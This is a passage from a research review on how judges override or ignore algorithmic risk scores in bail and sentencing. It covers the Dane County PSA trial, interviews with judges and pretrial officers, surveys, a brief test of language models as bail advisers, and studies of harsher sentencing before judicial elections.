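| Signature bond where the tool advised cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| All signature bonds | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

Most of the agreement between the judge and the tool would have happened without its advice. Her decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5 percent of cases when she saw the printout and 69.9 percent when she did not, so the printout accounts for only about 5.6 points. Ordinary court records cannot be used to separate the tool's effect from existing agreement, because they do not show what the judge would have done without the tool.

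The printout also left the number of signature bonds almost unchanged. It altered who got them.

Advice in both directions seems to have had some effect. Among people for whom the tool advised a signature bond, the share given cash bail was 14.9 percent without the printout and 11.4 percent with it. Among those for whom it advised cash bail, the share given a signature bond was 56.7 percent without the printout and 48.4 percent with it. Only the second change is larger than chance would usually produce, and only by a little. Harsh advice had the larger effect in percentage points, as we would expect if judges mainly feared being caught releasing someone against advice. But this is weak evidence about motive, because a far larger share of decisions differed from the harsh advice without the printout, which left more for it to change.

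The remaining lenient overrides are harder to explain by fear of blame. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most people released against the tool's advice had paid bail, which gave the judge some protection. In Dane County, nearly half of the people for whom the tool advised cash bail were released without paying anything, even though the judge had the advice in writing. The prosecutor had often agreed to the release, however, which may have protected her in another way.

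The trial cannot separate the effect of cover from the effect of information, because the printout supplied both. Prosecutors told Greiner and colleagues that their own searches of criminal records were sometimes less thorough than the ones staff ran for the PSA. A judge who changed her mind after reading the printout may have done so because she learned about an old conviction. Testing Albright's account would require a third group of cases, in which the judge saw the scores and the record but no recommendation.

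### Measuring errors that nobody sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for comparing judges with and without advice on two kinds of error, failures on a signature bond and needless cash bail. The method addresses the selection problem that needless cash bail can't be counted, because no one observes how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Suppose each group contains 100 defendants. Without advice, the judge gives 75 signature bonds, and 20 of those people fail while 55 behave. With advice, she again gives 75, but 17 fail and 58 behave. Let *N* be the number in each group who would behave if everybody got a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge has set cash bail needlessly for *N* − 55 people without advice and *N* − 58 people with it, and

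$$(N - 58) - (N - 55) = -3.$$

The unknown number cancels out. Advice has prevented three needless cash bails and three failures, or six errors per hundred cases.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This is reasonable, since someone on a signature bond has little reason to behave differently just because the judge had a printout. But the method gives only the difference between the two error rates, not the rates themselves.

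Imai and colleagues published counts that allow a rough estimate of how the advice changed judges' error rate. Of the 943 people whose judge had no printout, 211 got a signature bond and were arrested again, and 494 got one and were not. Among the 948 whose judge had the printout, the figures were 202 and 503. By this estimate, judges made 1.7 fewer errors per hundred cases with the advice. The same calculation for violent arrests gives 2.0 more errors per hundred.

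Both differences could easily be due to chance. After also adjusting for defendants' records, Ben-Michael and colleagues find no significant change in accuracy for any of the three outcomes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the raw counts give a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way for new arrests and 5 for violent ones. Adjustment should narrow these margins somewhat. The trial is large enough to rule out a dramatic gain, but it could still miss an improvement of two or three points.

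Imai and colleagues, working from the earlier version of the data, also found little overall effect. They saw signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores. Among women, 79 percent got a signature bond without the printout and 84 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. To estimate the advice's effect on safe and risky defendants separately, they had to assume that the recorded facts captured everything relevant that the judge knew. The later paper's comparison does not need that assumption, so it is the better guide to accuracy.

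### The tool on its own

No court let the PSA decide cases by itself, but the researchers know what it would have recommended in each one, so they can calculate limits on how well it would have performed alone.

In 195 of the 943 hearings without a printout, the judge gave a signature bond where the tool advised cash bail, so the court knows how those people behaved on release. If, for example, 140 of them behaved well, following the tool would have meant needless cash bail for all 140. In another 89 hearings the judge set cash bail where the tool advised a signature bond, and nobody knows how many of those people would have behaved well without it. Following the tool would therefore have led to 51 more needless cash bails than the judge imposed if all 89 would have behaved well, and up to 140 more if fewer would have.

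The 140 is invented, but the real result has the same form. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, for every outcome they used. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. For white defendants and for women, it was not statistically significant when the outcome was missing court or any new arrest. The tool's extra strictness also did not clearly reduce failures among people given signature bonds.

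Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered a range of values, from a needless cash bail being a hundredth as bad as a failure to its being a hundred times as bad. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent arrests, it favours her if a needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as an arrest, or equivalently, if an arrest is no more than about three times as bad as a needless bail. If a violent arrest is considered ten times as bad, the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence did not favour the tool at any ratio in the range.

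They also looked for the kinds of cases in which a judge should follow the tool, and identified a small group in which the person had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Giving advice only in the best-chosen cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

### Why the result differs from the mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than a tool, but the judge in the Dane County study did better than one. Both findings can be right because the tools had different tasks in the two studies.

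In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool had to match each judge's own release rate, so the comparison depended only on whom each released. The Dane County comparison used the recommendation unchanged. The recommendation was cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and the judge set it in about 25 percent. The comparison therefore tests the county's cut-off for recommending cash bail as well as the PSA's predictions.

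In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would fail on a signature bond. A judge sets cash bail for 25 people, 8 of whom would have failed. She makes 34 errors, because she sets 17 needless cash bails and releases 17 people who fail. A tool with a stricter cut-off sets cash bail for 36 people, 13 of whom would have failed. It makes 35 errors, with 23 needless bails and 12 failures, so the judge looks slightly better. If the cut-off were relaxed so that the tool also set cash bail for only 25 people, and 10 of them would have failed, it would make 15 errors of each kind, or 30 in all, which is fewer than the judge. The tool ranks people better than the judge does, but she wins the first comparison because the county set the cut-off too low.

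The measure used in the Dane County trial also favours leniency when it counts both kinds of error equally, because cash bail then reduces errors only if more than half of the people who get it would otherwise commit the misconduct being measured. Only about 5 percent of defendants in the trial were arrested for violence, so for that outcome almost every cash bail counts as a mistake, and whoever sets cash bail more often will nearly always look worse. Signature bonds for everybody might well have scored better than both the judge and the tool. The judge's better record therefore doesn't show that she had useful private information.

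The cut-off may not be the only explanation, because the PSA also seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County. Danser and colleagues report that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, and that the other two scales performed similarly. The studies also looked at different decisions, since Angelova and colleagues studied whether people got out of jail, while the Dane County papers study whether a judge required cash bail.

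The trial also involved few judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" in both groups, and The Good Men Project describes hearings before a single judge, while Danser and colleagues write of commissioners in the plural. Either way, the 1,891 cases provide a good deal of evidence about one or a few people and much less about judges in general. If Dane County's commissioner was like the one judge in ten who beat the tool in the mid-Atlantic city, the trial would have been a hard test of the tool, and another county could get the opposite result even if neither study was flawed.

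Because the same judge decides cases in both groups, differences in temperament cannot explain the result. But after a few months of printouts, the judge may learn which defendants tend to score high and apply that lesson in cases without a printout, which would make the advice look less influential than it was. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to prevent one case from affecting another, and Imai and colleagues report evidence that such carry-over was not a problem. Still, a general lesson about how the PSA works could carry over between unrelated defendants, and this would be hard to detect.

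### What the full trial found

Danser and colleagues' summary of the final report, which covers all 30 months, confirms that the advice had some effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 58 percent got a signature bond when the printout was absent and 45 percent when it was present. Most of those who didn't get a signature bond because of the printout got cash bail of $500 or less instead. For people with low scores, the printout made signature bonds more likely.

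The PSA had no other detectable effect, good or bad. New arrests occurred in 27 percent of cases without the printout and 28 percent with it, and there was no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout. If noise in judges' decisions were the main problem with bail, this consistency should have improved outcomes at least a little. Perhaps the advice made decisions more uniform without making them more accurate, as a tool with weak predictions would.

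Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses, the weak predictions and the possibility that bail itself changed little. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would fail on a signature bond but not under a stricter bail decision, and that the other 95 percent would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. Imai and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. About 30 percent of people given cash bail under $1,000 were arrested again, compared with 29 percent of people given signature bonds. (Commissioners may have chosen riskier people for cash bail, in which case this comparison understates its benefit.) If bail did change little, overriding the tool in Dane County mostly affected who had to find a few hundred dollars, and even perfect advice would have prevented few crimes.

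Circuit judges could consult the printouts when they reviewed a defendant's bail after the first hearing, but few did. One who did, Nicholas McNamara, told the researchers that he looked at the two risk scales and the record behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag, because he did not know how the tool calculated it, or to the recommendation. His account is consistent with wanting information but not instructions, though he is only one judge and sat on the county's criminal justice council.

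A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before Danser and colleagues' summary of the results appeared.

### Laboratory experiments with lay participants

Researchers had already run experiments on risk advice outside court, mostly with people who were not judges. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to estimate defendants' risk from short profiles, with or without a risk score. Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

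Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, gave lay participants real cases and varied whether they received a machine's prediction. The advice had only a small effect on their answers. Telling participants after each case what the defendant had done did not make them more willing to follow the advice.

These experiments remove several of the explanations for overrides. An online worker has no judicial reputation or courtroom authority to protect, and she knows nothing about the defendant beyond the profile. If people in her position still depart from good advice, overrides don't require fear of blame or private information, and ordinary overconfidence may be enough to produce them. But judges have decided thousands of cases and have much more at stake, so their overrides may have other causes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments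 allow a fair comparison of predictions only by simplifying the information that real judges face.

### Advice from language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County cases to test Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA, told it to act as a judge in the county, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's, and to more errors overall.

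No judge saw these answers, so the test measures the model's decisions, not how a judge would respond to them. The prompt also called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" but gave no threshold. Like the county's matrix, Llama 3 may have done badly because its cut-off was too strict. It is also an old model by now, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) comes closer to showing how judges react to a language model's work. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. Members of the chamber and judges then assessed the models' written work and found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, with one comment saying that a text "looks legitimate until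 you read it carefully".

The examiners had been asked to look for mistakes and had time to do it. A commissioner has only a few minutes for each defendant and hasn't been asked to look for mistakes. The PSA produces a points total without an argument, whereas a language model can supply fluent reasons for the same recommendation. Those reasons could make bad advice harder to override, or give a careful judge something to check. A trial like Dane County's could test this by giving one group of judges the model's recommendation alone and another the recommendation with its reasons.

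## What judges say and do in their own courts

Court records and trials show what judges decided when they had a risk score, but not why. Several researchers have asked judges about their reasons or watched them at work. Many of the judges paid the tools little attention, which is different from considering a recommendation and rejecting it.

### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool for judges, and courts began using it in July 2020. The tool estimates the chance that a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. It assigns up to 18 points based on age, gender, earlier convictions and a few other facts. Age adds 5 points for people under 21 and none for people over 49.

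Judges never see the total. If it is low or high, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report on the person's background. If it is in the middle, the box reads "NA". The commission hoped the reports would help judges find people who could be given a milder sentence than prison.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 judges in five counties and interviewed the 15 who agreed, along with three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five called the tool useless or worthless. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

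The response rate of 17 percent, normally a serious weakness, probably strengthens the finding here, because judges interested in risk tools are more likely to agree to talk about them. Some judges declined because they knew nothing about this tool. If the interested judges ignored it, the others are unlikely to have used it more.

Pruss blames the tool's failure mainly on how the courts and the commission were organised, starting with each county's habits in ordering pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contain information that a judge can get by talking to the defendant. None of the judges wanted to change their habits, so a prompt to order a report was of little use to them.

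A report can also take 60 days or more to prepare. A low-risk person facing a short sentence might spend longer in jail waiting for the report than the offence deserved. One judge refused to keep a defendant waiting eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

The prompt contained so little because the commission had cut the tool back after years of protest. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile. Community groups argued that the tool would deepen racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. An earlier version had shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed both, and activists counted that as a victory.

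The cuts made the message hard for judges to interpret. The same two words appear for low and high scores, so a judge cannot tell whether a defendant scored as a good candidate for leniency or as someone likely to reoffend. One judge said people might take the words as a sign of danger, the opposite of what the commission intended for low scorers. Over half of the judges told Pruss they would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending.

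Many judges also knew very little about the tool. One had wondered whether its advice would come by email. Another, who did not believe the county used such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had promised six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic derailed its information campaign. Pruss thinks bad timing was only part of the problem. During one of her interviews, the judge had an online training session running in the background.

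Better training alone would probably not have persuaded judges to use the tool. Four of the judges knew a lot about risk assessment and promoted it, but only one of them claimed to consult this tool regularly.

### Why distrust is not enough of an explanation

Psychologists call people's reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice "algorithm aversion", and they usually attribute it to a lack of confidence in the algorithm. Pruss found some of this among judges in Pennsylvania. One said in the first ten seconds of the conversation that voters had chosen "a judge, not a robot". About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others suspected racial bias, or thought that the tool might help a new judge but not an experienced one.

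Pruss doubts that these objections explain why judges ignored the tool. Judges tended to raise them late in the interview, after she had asked about their concerns. A small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and most said they complied with sentencing guidelines, which restrict a judge far more than a prompt to order a report does. In some counties, pre-sentence reports already included a more detailed risk assessment. One enthusiast for risk tools liked the commission's version but preferred the county's "shinier and faster" one.

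The order in which judges mention their reasons is weak evidence of how much each reason matters. A judge may find it easier to call a tool useless than to admit that she feels replaceable. Judges who willingly use one risk tool but ignore another are better evidence for Pruss's view, because they can't simply be averse to algorithms.

Pruss, who discloses that she campaigns against such technology, concludes that courts should stop using risk tools altogether. Pennsylvania's experience alone is weak evidence for that, because this tool gave judges so little to follow. It does more to show that a legislature can order a risk tool, wait ten years for it and get one that judges have no reason to use.

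### Resistance to being monitored

Angèle Christin did fieldwork among prosecutors and judges who used a pretrial tool, and Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used software that predicts where crime will happen. According to Pruss's summary of their work, both groups feared that managers would use the technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet or corrupting the data the systems relied on.

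Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, describes a southern courtroom from the same research where judges effectively ignored risk scores because they saw them as a way to oversee their decisions and make their skills redundant. Staff in some courts adjusted the answers they entered until the tool produced the result they already thought was right.

Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where a tool had also come to be used to monitor its users. Pennsylvania's tool was not meant for monitoring, and Pruss found only limited signs that judges feared being monitored, mostly among Philadelphia judges who resented any restriction on their discretion. This contrast fits the prediction that judges who guard their discretion will resist a tool more as it becomes more intrusive, but the comparison covers only a few workplaces, which differ in many other ways.

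Judges in both Pennsylvania and the southern courtroom ignored the scores, and their court records would look much the same, but the remedies would differ. A more informative tool might persuade judges who find the present one useless, while judges who fear monitoring might resist it even more, especially if the court also started to track how often they departed from the tool's advice.

### When judges cite the score and when they set it aside

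Pretrial judges have more reason to look at a score, because they decide quickly and often know little about the defendant. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, a high share for a group that rarely agrees to take part in research. Esthappan also interviewed 46 lawyers and pretrial officers and spent 50 hours watching hearings in one of the courts.

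The judges relied on scores most when they were short of time. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said he normally looks for the cause of a high score and decides whether he agrees with it. When he has rushed into court without reading the file, he turns straight to the number. If other judges work as Brown does, they depend on the score most when they are least able to catch its mistakes. Another judge, called Williams, knew the interview answers behind the scores could be wrong but still found very high and very low scores helpful.

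Judges disregarded scores that conflicted with their own view of the case, particularly of the charge. A judge called Garcia described a 62-year-old man accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. His long record gave him a high score, and pretrial staff recommended electronic monitoring or the strictest release conditions. She rejected the recommendation because she thought his old record made him look riskier than he was.

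Garcia also said that scores could be too low, because the tool did not count weapons or victims. Several months later, Esthappan watched her hear a battery case involving a gun with an extended magazine, which holds extra ammunition. The defence lawyer was arguing for release, citing a low score, when Garcia interrupted and ordered detention. Researchers can rarely check a judge's account against her conduct, but here the two matched. Garcia was using information that the tool did not, but neither the interview nor the hearing can show whether the weapon makes a defendant more likely to offend before trial.

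Judges also used scores to defend decisions they expected people to dislike. Judge Hall admitted he sometimes cites the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". At most of the hearings Esthappan watched, judges began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from the score, they said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

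Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively, which makes harsh decisions look legitimate. The evidence of selectivity is convincing, but the claim about harshness is less secure because some of the best examples involve leniency. Hall's example was about releasing someone a victim wanted locked up, and Garcia rejected harsh advice about the man with the crack cocaine. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews do not systematically show how these habits affect release, and suggests that researchers analyse courtroom transcripts to find out.

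Interviews also cannot show whether a judge had made up her mind before she looked at the score. When a judge cites a score to justify a decision, it may have influenced her, or she may have decided first and cited it afterwards as support. The Dane County trial suggests that both happen, because the printout changed some decisions but most would have matched the tool's advice without it.

Judges also trusted the scores more when they trusted the people who prepared them. Judges in the southern county, who hardly knew their pretrial officers, were more sceptical of the scores than judges who worked closely with theirs.

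### Explanations about a defendant who does not exist

If judges ignore scores because they can't see how they are produced, explaining the scores might help. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn’t happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested this with eight state judges from two states, who averaged 16 years on the bench and already used the PSA in their courts. Each judge saw several invented defendants, based on real cases from Iowa, and thought aloud while deciding whether to release them.

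After each decision, the researchers showed the judge a "counterfactual explanation", a list of small changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. For the 21-year-old in the Kentucky jail, a similar explanation might show that his score for new arrest would be lower if he were 23. A judge who saw how much the score depended on his age might trust it less or adjust for his age herself.

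The explanations did not have this effect on any of the judges. At first they thought the defendant's record had changed. One asked what the new pending charge was, and others were baffled that the same man could have become both more and less risky. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they stopped considering them, and one judge's protest became the paper's title.

Yacoby and colleagues suspected that they had explained the idea badly, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of them could then describe it correctly in their own words, but they still disregarded it when making decisions.

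The researchers think legal training is responsible. Lawyers often reason about things that did not happen, such as whether a victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had acted differently. Those questions concern what a person did. A judge at a bail hearing has to decide about the defendant in front of her, and has no obvious reason to ask about the same person with a different past. This fits the view that judges feel they owe each defendant a decision on his own case.

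A simpler reason is that the judges already gave the scores little weight, so they had little use for details about how sensitive the scores were. Most said they looked first at the charge and the record behind the score. One reported never looking at the recommendations in court and thought the PSA worthless for domestic violence cases.

One judge did see a use for the explanations. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would want to know what was wrong with the underlying maths. If the recommendation depended on an old missed court date and the defendant had since been through treatment, the judge might give the missed date less weight. Explanations may therefore work better when judges can ask about a particular fact during a hearing than when they get a long list of changes on paper.

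The exercise also revealed misunderstandings about a tool that these judges used regularly. One judge objected when a young man with a single charge scored 2 for "new criminal activity", apparently mistaking the forecast for a count of charges. Another believed that judges had been told to follow the recommendations. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered trainers telling judges that the final decision was theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. Misunderstanding a tool can evidently lead judges to follow it as well as to depart from it.

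### Whether judges know their own reasons

Two of the eight judges said they relied mainly on the facts of the case, but then described deferring to the tool. One accepted its advice when the scores were very high or very low. The other did so when the recommendation was close to the judge's own view, for consistency. Yacoby and colleagues warn that people are bad at describing how they think. Judges may also play down a tool's influence because admitting it would seem to diminish their independence.

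In Pruss's interviews with 15 judges, nine remarked, without being asked, that judges don't like being told what to do. None of the nine thought this applied to themselves. If professional pride leads judges to override tools, interviews are a poor way to measure how often this happens, because judges recognise that pride more readily in their colleagues than in themselves.

Judges' answers deserve more weight when they are unflattering to the judge. A judge who says she cares about each defendant as an individual may well be telling the truth, but her profession expects that answer. Hall had less reason to invent his admission that he uses scores as a justification, because it reflects less well on him. Even when judges are frank, though, interviews with eight, 15 or 27 of them can establish that a motive exists but not how common it is.

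### What larger surveys add

Surveys cover more judges and find them less hostile to the tools than Pennsylvania's experience suggests. In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. So at least 16 percent reported deciding in line with the recommendations more often than they agreed with the scores. Some of them may be deferring to the tool, while others may reach the same decision for their own reasons. A judge who departs from the recommendations in a third of her cases could also answer "often."

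Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt surveyed 137 judges in 37 states about risk assessment at sentencing. According to Garrett and Monahan, the great majority supported using it in some way, but many thought their own judgment was more accurate. The judges were also more willing to use it to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones. Chanenson and Hyatt caution that their sample was small and unrepresentative.

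A strong majority of the Virginia judges surveyed by Garrett and Monahan agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing people eligible for the state's risk assessment tool. A sizable minority disliked the idea, including one who paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics". Some did not fully realise that the tool was available, which is unsurprising because judges received almost no training in it.

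Judges differ widely in practice as well as in attitude. In the 2016 fiscal year, some Virginia judges gave an alternative to prison to only 7 percent of the people whom the tool rated low risk, while others gave one to 85 percent. Differences in caseload may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

The Virginia survey also points to a practical reason for overrides that has little to do with the judge's motives. A strong majority of judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge may accept that a man is low risk and still send him to jail because the local drug programme is full or doesn't exist. Garrett and Monahan cite an earlier survey on juvenile justice in four states, in which half of the judges and probation officers said they frequently overrode recommendations. Judges were especially likely to do so where placements were scarce.

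A shortage of treatment places probably explains only some of Virginia's harsh overrides. Among the low-risk people who did receive an alternative sentence, 86 percent got supervised probation and 47 percent went to a local jail instead of prison, often combined with other measures. Only 20 percent got treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Most alternative sentences therefore did not depend on a treatment place, although the people judges refused to divert may have had a greater need for treatment.

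The largest of these surveys, *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools* (Fine, Le and Miller, 2023), analysed 381 judges' answers to a question about whether artificial intelligence could remove bias from bail and sentencing. Many feared that it would make bias worse or that computers would replace them. Judges were more open to using it as an aid, provided that researchers tested it and courts had guidelines for its use. These answers are a guide to judges' general mood but weak evidence about overrides, because the question mentioned artificial intelligence, while most courts use a short list of points. A judge who fears artificial intelligence may be comfortable with such a list.

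### Overrides that happen before the hearing

Someone else may change a recommendation before the judge sees it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of those interviewed were pretrial officers or supervisors, and only one was a judge. Two-thirds of the interviews were in Virginia, where officers statewide use the same pretrial tool and collect some of the information for it by interviewing defendants in jail.

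The same facts can produce different scores depending on who enters them. One Virginia officer counted a defendant as employed if he worked 20 hours a week, even off the books. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse without specifying how far back "the past" goes.

Some officers also changed answers deliberately. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether the recommendation changed. Usually it didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes let the defendant have the better result.

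Some defendants have no score because they were never interviewed. Pretrial officers in one area suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused interviews, to avoid arranging them. A public defender said that courts could hold a refusal against the defendant, even though it is no indication of whether he will return to court.

Virginia also lets officers override the tool openly in up to 15 percent of cases, as long as they give a written reason. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding comments that support a different decision. Kentucky has tried to reduce this kind of variation by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres. But its officers still write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history, and what they choose to emphasise can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation.

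Officers' changes affect how researchers count overrides. Suppose the tool recommends release, an officer changes the recommendation to detention, and the judge detains the man. Researchers who compare her decision with the tool's recommendation will count a harsh override, while those who use the officer's version will count adherence. If the officer instead changed an answer used to calculate the score, the file will show only the resulting score and a decision that followed it.

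The officers' reasons resemble those that researchers suspect in judges. Several officers recommended jail for people with severe addictions because they thought those people would be safer there, although the tool does not measure danger to oneself. Others worried about being blamed. After prosecutors made officers at one agency feel personally responsible for the recommendations, the agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and not the staff's opinion.

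Another officer always advised against release in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if the defendant attacked someone else. "Let the judge override me", the officer said. A judge who wants to release the defendant must then go against an officer's written advice, which leaves the judge more exposed to blame.

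## Blame, elections and the judge's own risk

When a pretrial officer leaves a hard decision to the judge, the judge also takes the blame for it, and in most of the United States she can lose her job as a result. Trial judges in 39 states must periodically stand for election, according to *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004). Opponents can run against a sitting judge in 29 of those states, while the other ten hold retention elections, in which voters decide only whether she stays. In seven more states, the legislature, the governor or a commission decides whether a judge stays.

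Voters seldom remove a judge, but when they do, other judges notice. Penny White lost her seat on Tennessee's Supreme Court in 1996 after a campaign over a death penalty case. In Mother Jones' *3 Problems With Recalling the Judge You Hate* (2017), Alicia Bannon of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, recalls that judges began to talk about being "Penny Whited" in their own elections.

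Fear of blame can explain how judges treat a risk tool only if releasing someone who then offends threatens a judge more than jailing someone who would not have offended, and if the judge expects the tool's advice to change how much blame she gets. Studies of elections provide evidence for the first condition but not the second, because they compare criminal sentences at different points in a judge's term without looking at risk scores.

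### Why voters mostly hear about leniency

Most voters know almost nothing about their trial judges, so a single notorious case can decide how they vote. Huber and Gordon mention a Chicago judge who lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a defendant accused of attacking a police officer. They compare this oversight to a fire alarm, because nobody monitors judges routinely but police officers, victims' groups and ambitious legislators draw attention to decisions that look wrong to them.

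Public alarm about sentencing nearly always concerns leniency. Reporters can quickly find out that a man committed a new crime after a short sentence. But nearly every prisoner claims his sentence is too long, so the claim is not news, and proof of a wrongful punishment usually takes years to emerge.

Politicians generally move towards their voters' views as an election approaches, so a senator who is more conservative than her state should become a little more liberal. Huber and Gordon expect judges to become harsher, however lenient or harsh they already are, because voters rarely hear about excessive punishment.

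Judges may fear losing elections even though sitting judges nearly always win, because they may be keeping their seats by carefully avoiding angering voters. Aspin and Hall (1994, cited in Huber and Gordon) surveyed 645 judges in states with retention elections and concluded that the elections shaped judges' behaviour even though the chance of losing was low.

### Harsher sentences before an election

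Huber and Gordon tested their prediction on 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. They chose a state where elections should matter little, because its judges serve ten-year terms and then run for retention unopposed. Judges in the same district came up for retention in different years, which let them separate the effect of an approaching election from the effects of changes that hit every court at once. They also controlled for the sentence the state's guidelines recommended.

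Judges about to face the voters gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges at the start of their terms. The lower figure comes from comparing each judge with herself at different times. The median sentence was about a year, so the increase was 24 to 37 percent. The effect was smaller in the middle of a term, when judges imposed most sentences. Huber and Gordon attribute 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to the elections, or four to six weeks per case. They assume that a judge on her first day gives no thought to the next election, so the true total may be higher.

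Judges in Washington State serve four-year terms and can face opponents when they run for re-election. In *Crime, punishment, and politics*, Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) found that sentences for serious crimes there were about 10 percent longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. The average sentence for those crimes was 67 months, so the difference is about half a year.

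In their 2012 draft, Berdejó and Yuchtman check whether something other than politics could make sentences rise and fall every four years. Sentences from judges in their last term before retirement showed no cycle, and neither did sentences for less serious crimes, which interest the public and the press less. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judicial elections follow a different calendar, did not follow Washington's pattern. The retiring judges are the most persuasive comparison, because they did the same work in the same courts with no election ahead of them.

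Much of Washington's increase came from sentences above the range the state's guidelines advised. These sentences became 50 percent more common over the election cycle, but made up only about 6 percent of serious cases. They are the closest thing in these studies to a harsh override, although the guidelines were not a risk tool. Judges facing an election departed from official advice more often, in the direction that is safe in Albright's model.

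Washington's judges also had reason to think people were watching. Between mid-1995 and the end of 2006, the state's major newspapers ran 13,404 stories involving these judges, nearly as many as the 14,434 involving city council members. About four-fifths of the stories that also mentioned sentencing concerned violent crime.

### Ten states instead of one

Judges do not become harsher before elections in every state. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, collected sentencing records from ten states, including three that earlier researchers had studied. They again found electoral cycles in those three (Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina), but no clear cycle in the other six states that elect judges. Of the three positive results, only North Carolina's is statistically significant under both of the methods they used to calculate margins of error.

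The other states include Kentucky and Virginia, which supply much of the best evidence on judges and risk tools. In Kentucky, sentences for serious crimes averaged 166 months and were only about ten days longer at the end of a judge's term. But the margin of error is nearly 18 months in either direction, so the study could have missed a cycle as large as Washington's.

Virginia's legislature appoints the judges and almost always reappoints them. If anything, sentences there became shorter as reappointment approached, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet many Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they are blamed more for some mistakes than for others. If they were right, the pressure must come from something other than elections, perhaps the press, the legislators who reappoint them or their colleagues.

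Dippel and Poyker find that the best predictor of an electoral cycle is how often sitting judges face a challenger. Kentucky fits this poorly, because 33 percent of its judicial elections had a challenger, about the same as Washington's 32 percent. But Kentucky's races attracted only 6 donors each, compared with 30 in Washington. With only ten states, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

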